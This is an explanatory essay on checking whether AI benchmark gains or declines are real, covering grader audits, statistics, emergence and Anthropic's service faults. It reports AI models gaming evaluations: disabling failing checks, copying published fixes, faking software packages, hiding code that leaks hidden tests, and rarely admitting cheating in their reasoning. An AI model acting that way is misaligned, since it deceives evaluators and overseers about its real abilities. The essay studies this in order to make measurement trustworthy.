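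People with the right expertise have to read the disputed work, and they should read passes as well as fails, because auditing only fails can raise a score but never lower it. In *VADE* (2026), human reviewers graded 60 finance and law answers, 30 that a model grader had passed and 30 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. They upheld 24 of the passes and 25 of the fails, so an audit of only the fails would have missed the six passes they did not uphold.

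If those rates held for a model with a score of 80%, auditing only its failures would raise the score to about 83%. Auditing its passes as well would lower the score to about 67%, because a fifth of the passes would become fails and only a sixth of the much smaller number of fails would become passes. Thirty answers of each kind are too few for precise rates, but auditing only failures biases the score upward whatever the exact rates are.

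Reviewers can also bias a comparison by checking only the new model's failures. They will restore points to the new model, but any correct answers from the old model that were marked wrong will stay that way. They should sample passes and fails from both models, hide which model wrote each answer, and apply every correction to both scores.

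## Look for wrong or copied work marked correct

A false pass can be incomplete work, or correct work that the model copied from someone who had already solved the problem.

### Tests that accept incomplete work

A coding benchmark's tests cover only what someone thought to check. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark that OpenAI had judged about 30% broken. They discarded 33 of its 731 tasks, mainly because the tests were too weak. One discarded task required the agent to add a cache, which keeps data for later use. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

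Careful review before release doesn't catch all such faults. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had an agent try to cheat on every one. For the later post *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well the tests covered each task, then checked the 15 tasks with the lowest ratings. Two were fine, three were outside the blogger's expertise, and the other ten had real problems. One task asked the agent to recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but the tests checked only the contents of the final files, and the agent could read a folder containing copies of those files.

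CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own past runs for models that had used such gaps. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that clearly wouldn't work as a real fix. In one case it disabled the failing check without fixing the cause. On CVE-Bench, agents must attack a server through a specified software flaw, but the grader checked only whether the attack had the right effect, such as making the server unresponsive. At least five models produced the effect on some tasks without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, overloaded the server.

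A project's maintainers may also reject code that passes the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review solutions by models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Not all of those are false passes, since maintainers also reject working code for its style, and METR doesn't treat the result as evidence of a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

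### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from public software projects whose developers have already made the required changes, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the answer. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models, published a study of how often this happens. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a model audit 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning effort, without telling the auditor which attempts had passed.

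The auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts. In 57% of the transcripts, it found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's version history, which the test environment included by mistake.

Jain then removed the history, blocked the internet except for sites that distribute software packages, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one percentage point.

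Why did Opus 4.8 lose only 14 points if it had copied 63% of its successes? A model that copies an answer may also be able to work it out. Let s be the original score, c the share of successes that were copied, and r the share of the copied tasks that the model can solve without the shortcut. If the results on all other tasks stay the same, then

restricted score = s(1 − c) + s × c × r.

With s = 87.1% and c = 0.63, a model that could solve none of the copied tasks would have scored 32%. The actual score of 73.0% gives an r of about 0.74, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about 300 of the roughly 400 tasks whose answers it had copied. Results on the other tasks will have varied a little between runs, but even if every task it failed the first time had passed the second time, r would still be at least 0.51.

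Dan and colleagues counted this directly for an unnamed frontier model. It had copied the published solution on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, it still solved 237 of those (68%). The other 114 tasks account for 15.6 points on a 731-task benchmark, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's test.

So the 63% describes the model's behaviour, and the 14-point fall is a better, though inexact, guide to how much copying inflated the score. CAISI had seen o3 install a newer version of a library and read the fix there, and Jain's restricted setup still allowed package downloads, so the 73.0% may include some copied work. On the other hand, an agent without the internet loses documentation it could fairly have used. Neither restriction addresses contamination.

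### When copying looks like progress

Jain also tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering more programming languages. These are some of the results:

| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
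| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points and the restricted score by 6.0. Some of the gain was real, but about 60% of it depended on access to the history and the internet. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth of the 18 to last on the restricted score.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models exploit tests far more often, though the gaps for GPT models were generally smaller. Later results don't support a steady rise. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models judge 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used an exploit that affected its grade. These are their results for SWE-Bench Pro:

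| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The setups differed between models, including in what history and websites the agents could reach, so the models' habits may not explain all of the rise and fall. On Terminal-Bench the rates were much lower, from about 1% to 13%.

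The fall has an awkward consequence for anyone comparing versions. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, and on 12 of the 13, Fable 5 had passed with a violation. A reader who saw only the scores would think that the newer model had got worse at programming. It may simply have stopped copying. (The comparison covers only tasks that the earlier models had passed, so it exaggerates any decline in the overall score.)

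### Two corrections

A developer who finds copied answers may need to correct a published score. The makers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open Chinese coding model, first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, they had used outdated test environments that let it see later changes to the code. They reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The correction, equal to 26 of the 500 tasks, removed a five-point lead over GPT-5.1, for which OpenAI had reported 76.3%.

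Epoch AI avoids the problem by deleting all history after the date of each bug report and running the test without network access. BrowseComp can't be run offline because it tests whether a model can find the answers to 1,266 questions on the web. A model can therefore take a shortcut by finding a page that gives away the answer to a benchmark question.

Anthropic revised two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after a better detection method found unintended solutions. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model shows that it handled the two scores differently:

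| Setup | First score | Unintended solutions found | Correction | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 83.97% | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.73% |
| Several agents | 86.81% | 11 | Leaks blocked and questions rerun, 8 still right | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by three questions. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong in the second case, the score would have been 85.94%, even though the model could answer 8 of them properly. The effect is tiny here, but the same choice would have made a difference of about 40 points for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro.

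### A nine-point gain from a broken harness

A model can also score higher because of a fault in the harness, without copying anything. Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested a newer model as a data analyst, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk he gave, he was ready to tell Anthropic's researchers about the gain but read the transcripts first.

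The newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, a reasonable practice that happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Arize doesn't explain what the defect was or how many points of the gain remained.

The newer model's answers may well have been correct. If so, the gain was false because the defect caused the older model's equally good work to fail. Reading only the newer model's transcripts would not have revealed this. Buleandra compared the two models' transcripts side by side.

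### Is finding the answer an ability?

A score that includes copied fixes will overstate how well the model would handle a new bug in a company's own software, where there is no solution to download. Jain accepts that some tests should still leave the history and the internet open, because an engineer who discovers that someone has already fixed a bug should usually reuse the fix.

CAISI judges a solution by what the evaluator meant to test, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. It also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that keep to the task.

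Exploiting a test can take skill. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. That matters when assessing whether the model could break into computer systems, but it is poor evidence that the model could have done the software task it was given. Many other shortcuts take hardly any skill, such as reading an answer that someone left in a folder.

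How often a model cheats is also a poor measure of its capability. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations had attempted it, but its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. A model that never exploits a test might still be able to. To measure that skill, an evaluator would have to ask every model to exploit a test.

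### How to check successful work

Someone has to read successful transcripts from both models being compared. An AI reviewer can sort them first. CAISI recommends starting with a reviewer that flags too much, such as every internet search, then narrowing its instructions as people check the flags. CAISI's AI reviewers became more reliable when they were given the intended solution.

CAISI also told its reviewers whether each attempt had succeeded, because they had trouble telling on their own. Jain instead hid the result from the auditor. Hiding it seems better when the only question is whether an agent copied its answer, since a reviewer who knows that an attempt passed may look harder for a reason to reject it.

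Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often wrote nothing about it in their chain of thought. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

Next, the evaluator should close the shortcut and rerun the test for both models. Rerunning only the flagged successes, as Anthropic did, takes fewer runs, but it can only lower a score, because some successes will turn into failures by chance and no failures are rerun. Also rerunning some unflagged successes shows how often a success fails by chance.

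The evaluator should restrict internet access no more than necessary. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites. It also rewrote its prompts after noticing that it had not forbidden models to look up solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. GPT-5 had found answers online in three instances and o3 in one.

The new transcripts need reading too. Luo and colleagues found that after they blocked one route to an answer, agents could still reach the same information by another. When Dan and colleagues cut off the network, some agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one. These agents' work passed in the environment they had been using but failed when the researchers regraded it in a clean copy.

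Finally, the evaluator should publish the original and restricted scores, the share of successes flagged, and what the agents could access. The evaluator should also publish the prompts, because Jain saw more attempts to exploit the test when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) similarly recommends that comparisons on SWE-Bench Pro either use environments without the later history or state that the models were exposed to it.

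METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

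METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Excluding those attempts left several long tasks with no data, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement of what the model can do.

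## Test the difference against chance and against other metrics

Even when every question is sound and every mark is correct, two runs of the same model rarely get the same score. A difference between two models' scores is evidence about the models only if it is larger than chance would readily produce. Researchers often skip this check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

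### Luck in the questions and in the answers

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its developers could have asked. A model might score higher or lower on another, equally fair sample. The model's answers also vary, because its words are sampled partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise and the variation between answers prediction noise. The total variance is the sum of the two, as it was earlier for the variation between questions and between prompts.

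Running the same test ten times shows only how much the score varies by chance in the model's answers. That is enough for a claim about those particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. A claim about ability also has to account for chance in which questions were chosen. Wang criticises error bars on Terminal-Bench that came only from repeated runs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for both. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

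SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score's standard error is the typical distance between the score and the average the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose a model scores 70% on 200 questions and its update scores 64%. The standard errors are 3.2 and 3.4 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.2² + 3.4²), or 4.7 points, and the interval would be about ±9 points. The true change could then be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 3.

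But both versions answered the same questions, so we can compare them one question at a time:

| | Update right | Update wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 124 | 16 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 56 |

The 180 questions with the same result both times say nothing about which version is better. With b answers that turned wrong and c that turned right, the standard error of the difference is

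SE = √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n].

The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so the interval is about ±4 points and the loss is probably between 2 and 10 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen 1.2% of the time.

The same 6-point fall would be much weaker evidence if 46 answers had turned wrong and 34 had turned right, because the paired interval would then be almost ±9 points. Readers can't work out these counts from the two scores, so evaluators should publish them. Without the counts, readers can use the standard error of a single score as a rough substitute for that of the paired difference. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually close when there is one answer per question. In the example, this gives about ±6.5 points, so for a typical pair of models the 6-point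 fall would be just short of statistically significant.

These intervals are unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 30 out of 30 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's success rate were certainly 100%. An exact calculation gives an interval from 88% to 100%. For paired results, the coin-toss calculation behind the 1.2% works on tests of any size.

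### Related questions and repeated runs

All these calculations assume the questions are independent. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, a model that misreads a passage may get every question on it wrong. Miller measured the effect on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

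The worked example could fail in the same way. Suppose the 16 answers that turned wrong all came from four passages, and the 4 that turned right came from a fifth. The evidence is then closer to four changes against one. Five coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 38% of the time.

Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces the luck in the answers. Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times. The gain can be large, as Wang shows for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, with two models that score around 50%:

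| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

When a model answers each of 200 questions ten times, the right method is to average the ten marks for each question, then compare the 200 averages. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent results would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Averaging doesn't reduce the luck in which questions the test includes.

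Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose its most likely word, which removes randomness from its answers with less computation than repeated runs. Miller advises against it because it can turn that randomness into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't remove. For example, on a true/false test, a model that would get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would now always get the first right and the second wrong.

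### The largest of many changes

If a developer tests an update on 20 independent benchmarks and the update made no difference, at least one benchmark will still show a significant change at the usual 5% level 64% of the time. The 16-to-4 split is convincing if the developer ran only that test, but less so if it was the most extreme of 20 results, because chance alone would produce at least one that extreme about 21% of the time.

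The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 benchmarks, the threshold becomes 0.25%, which the 16-to-4 split doesn't meet. The number should include unpublished comparisons. It grows quickly on leaderboards, since six models make 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six open models on 1,497 questions and recommends pairing the questions and correcting for the number of comparisons before making claims about rank.

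The largest of many changes is likely to be an overestimate, as is the score of the best of ten prompts. New questions on the same subject give a fairer estimate, and a single planned retest needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

Comparing a model with itself shows whether the error bars are wide enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, which compares two samples from one model, so any difference between them cannot be a real change. If an analysis finds significant differences in many more than 5% of these comparisons, its intervals are too narrow. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the worked example had this problem, its paired interval would widen from ±4 points to somewhere between ±7 and ±11, and the fall could easily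 be due to chance.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the model stayed the same. A test with 50 questions will often miss a loss of 10 points. To support a claim of no change, an evaluator should choose a margin in advance, say 3 points, and check that the whole interval lies inside it.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

A difference that passes these tests is probably not due to chance, but its size still depends on the metric, the rule that turns outputs into a score. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps and a single mistake makes it fail the task. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

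| Accuracy per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | about 0% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | about 0% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |

When accuracy per step rises by 8 points, from 90% to 98%, success on the 20-step task rises by 55 points. Someone who saw only the 20-step scores might conclude that the agent had suddenly acquired a new skill, while someone who saw only the accuracy per step might think progress was slowing down, even though the agent could now complete tasks five times as long.

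Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well this arithmetic describes real models. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

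Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the constant p in the table is a simplification. Accuracy fell partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers planted errors in the record of previous turns, later accuracy dropped further. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

The same arithmetic applies to the Tower of Hanoi puzzles in the Apple study. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and a first mistake around move 40 is consistent with an accuracy of roughly 98% per move. A model with that accuracy would complete the puzzle about 1% of the time, so the reported collapse could occur even if the model gets nearly every move right. Sinha and colleagues argue that such failures come from errors in carrying out a plan, not from an inability to reason.

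A threshold can have a similar effect on a task with one step. For example, a multiple-choice test may count the model's most probable option as its answer. If the probability of the right option rises from 24% to 26% while each of the other three falls from just over 25% to just under it, the mark goes from 0 to 1. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a threshold score can jump even when the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps. In its experiments with trained models, scores jumped on items that required several correct fields but rose gradually on items with one field.

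A threshold on each question makes the average score jump only if the model passes many of the thresholds at about the same time. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the model will pass their thresholds at different times and its average will rise smoothly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not predict it. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

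One example was three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, gives the accuracy of three models of increasing size. The last column shows the per-digit accuracy that would produce each score if every answer had three digits and errors were independent.

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied accuracy per digit |
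|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The score for whole answers rises by about 6 points per doubling of model size at first and then by 19. The implied accuracy per digit rises by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in ability came from the metric. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact-match accuracy, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, the improvement was gradual.

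They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right. A small test can miss this, because a model that succeeds on 0.1% of problems will score zero on a 200-question test about 82% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there. The jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also created a jump themselves, using small image networks that improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures. The networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below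 a chosen cutoff.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises the problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which could make 88,000 combinations, so some would show a jump by chance. The paper concludes that some of the claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that its results don't rule out emergent abilities.

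One objection to partial credit is that it can reward useless work. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but may be only one token away from the right answer. Someone who needs the sum can't use an answer with most of the digits right. The same applies to an agent that completes 19 of the 20 steps in a bank transfer or a cyberattack. The all-or-nothing score may therefore be the one that matters in practice, and if so, a jump in that score is a real jump in usefulness, even if the underlying skill grew steadily.

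Some abrupt changes remain under smooth metrics. Berti and colleagues note that Wei's team had already found some, including one in a task on the periodic table. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and tracked their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On the exam benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, the models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. Performance improved gradually after that point, so this is better evidence that improvement begins suddenly than that ability jumps.

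*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. The researchers trained hundreds of small models on addition, identical except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At some sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to handle longer numbers and a group that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump in performance. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error.

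Their experiment with a real language model is harder to interpret. They reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it 80 times on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of models scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. Since guessing would score about 25%, the models near zero had failed to give valid answers. Much of the gap between the groups therefore came from learning the multiple-choice format, so it is weak evidence about whether models gain knowledge suddenly.

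Other recent evidence is also mixed. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes a study by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 models on 12 leaderboard benchmarks, which found no sharp transition on any of them. Combining so many different models could smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families. The survey also describes a study in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Models learned almost none of the facts until the biographies made up a certain share of the training data, and this transition persisted under a continuous measure of loss.

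The choice of metric explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but not all abrupt learning. Anyone claiming a sudden gain should at least show that it is still sudden under a different metric and, if they can afford one, in a second training run.

### What to decide before the test

The evaluator should first choose the smallest change that would affect a decision, because that determines how many questions the test needs. Let d be the share of questions on which the two models' results differ, and δ the smallest change that matters. To detect that change 80% of the time at the 5% level, a paired test with one answer per question needs about

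n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ².

| Smallest change that matters | Questions needed if 10% of results differ | Questions needed if 40% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 210 | 860 |
| 3 points | 860 | 3,500 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 31,000 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference. That example assumes no randomness in the answers. With one answer per question and the amount of randomness that Miller assumes elsewhere, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions. If the benchmark is too small and nobody can add questions, repeated runs will help, but the evaluator may still be able to detect only large changes.

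A developer should also choose the main metric before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, they could report exact match when it makes a gain look dramatic and partial credit when it makes a loss look small. The choice depends on the claim. Whole-task success is the natural metric for whether an agent can do a job unaided. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend a continuous metric for predicting the next model's score, because it shows progress while whole-task success is still near zero.

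The comparison should include a second metric, also chosen in advance. For a 20-step task, it could be the share of steps completed correctly. If whole-task success rises from 12% to 67% while accuracy per step rises from 90% to 98%, the two results are consistent and the apparent leap is steady improvement. If success rises that much while accuracy per step stays at 90%, the mistakes must have become concentrated in fewer tasks, and the transcripts may show which kinds of task the model still gets wrong.

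## Recognise a change that is real

When one of these checks overturns a claim, the model may still have changed. People often look for figures because they have noticed something, and the first figures they find may be poor. BridgeBench's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 was invalid because the two runs used different tasks, but in the same month Anthropic confirmed that three of its changes had made Claude Code worse. The most quoted evidence of GPT-4's decline was also faulty, but the model did stop writing out its reasoning in 2023.

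A real change can have several causes. The developer may have altered the model's weights, the servers may be running the model incorrectly, a default setting may be different, or the product may be sending a worse prompt. Users get worse answers in every case, but the model's capability changes only if its weights do. A claim that a model "got worse" is therefore incomplete without an explanation of which part changed.

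### What a real change predicts

| Check | What to expect if the change is real | Why a real change might still fail the check |
|---|---|---|
| Second extractor | The difference stays about the same size | Only the format of the replies changed, which still breaks software that reads them |
| Balanced items | Accuracy on yes-cases and no-cases doesn't move in opposite directions | The model became more cautious, which is a change in behaviour |
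| Several prompts | The difference appears under most of them | It affects only one kind of use, such as long sessions |
| Repaired answer key | The difference remains after both models are regraded | Both models are close to the maximum score |
| Independent tests of the same ability | Other evaluators find a change in the same direction | They reach the model by a route that the fault doesn't touch |
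| Reversing the suspected cause | The change goes away | Several causes overlap, and the others remain |

Reversal is the strongest evidence because the evaluator changes only one thing. The equivalent test for a gain is to give the older model the same tools, attempts and budget as the new one. If the older model catches up, the gain came from those conditions.

A change in scores that fails a check can still be real if someone can explain the failure and test the explanation. A comparison between models can also hold after a large correction to their scores. For example, the models' ranking on FrontierMath stayed similar after the benchmark was repaired.

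### Claude's faulty answers in 2025

In August 2025, some users of Claude got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text, or code with syntax errors. Anthropic confirmed a fault that had affected some requests to Opus 4.1 over 56.5 hours, although complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded (Willison, 2025).

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in how the company ran its models. The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this far more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

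Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could get a long run of bad answers while another got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Google Cloud's service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted, so someone who tested Claude there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

The second fault was a server misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which produced the stray characters. The third was in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. An older workaround had hidden this fault until 26 August, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change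 the result.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging also dilutes a fault that affects few requests. If a share q of requests go wrong and accuracy on those drops by D points, the average score falls by q × D. If D was 20, the score would have fallen by 0.16 points in early August and 3.2 points in the worst hour. On a 500-question test with a score of 80%, the margin of error is about ±3.5 points, so even the drop in the worst hour could have been mistaken for chance. A test that bypassed the normal routing would have missed the first fault completely. Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on its production systems.

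Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis too. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company credits users' detailed reports with helping to isolate the faults.

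The fault was in the infrastructure, and Anthropic fixed it without retraining any model. Anthropic confirmed the token-ranking fault in Haiku 3.5, but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

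| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| A bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour |
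| An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | The first set of tests showed no loss |

The first change was a setting, and users could undo it by choosing high effort. The other two were faults in the product. The same models worked as before through Anthropic's programming interface, so a developer who tested them there and found no decline and a Claude Code user who found a large one could both have been right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change also affected different users at different times, which made the symptoms hard to reconcile.

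A benchmark that starts a fresh session for every task and never pauses for an hour can't trigger the second fault. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing it because two unrelated experiments interfered, and one of them hid the fault in most sessions. It took over a week to find the cause.

Anthropic found the third fault when it removed lines from Claude Code's instructions and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with one of the instructions in place. This result alone is modest evidence, because Anthropic gives no margin of error and picked it out from several tests. But the drop appeared in two models, and removing the instruction had little downside. A drop this small is easy to miss without a large test.

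Outside trackers face the same difficulty. One tracker, discussed in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, reported a fall of about 4% in Claude Code's accuracy over a month, in January 2026. It appeared to run 50 tasks once a day, while a co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With 50 tasks and a score near 50%, one day's result has a margin of error of about ±14 points. A month of results is much more informative. The three changes in Anthropic's report can't explain the fall, because they all came after it.

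Some of the evidence critics offered was poor, even though the decline was real. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models doesn't show whether Claude Code got worse in March.

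Many users suspected that Anthropic was making its models worse to save computing power. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models, but it made all three changes to save time or tokens, so the users were partly right about the cause.

### A real jump in hacking skill, and an unclear one

Gains need to be checked in the same way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make a program do something it shouldn't, such as run an attacker's code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two claims separately.

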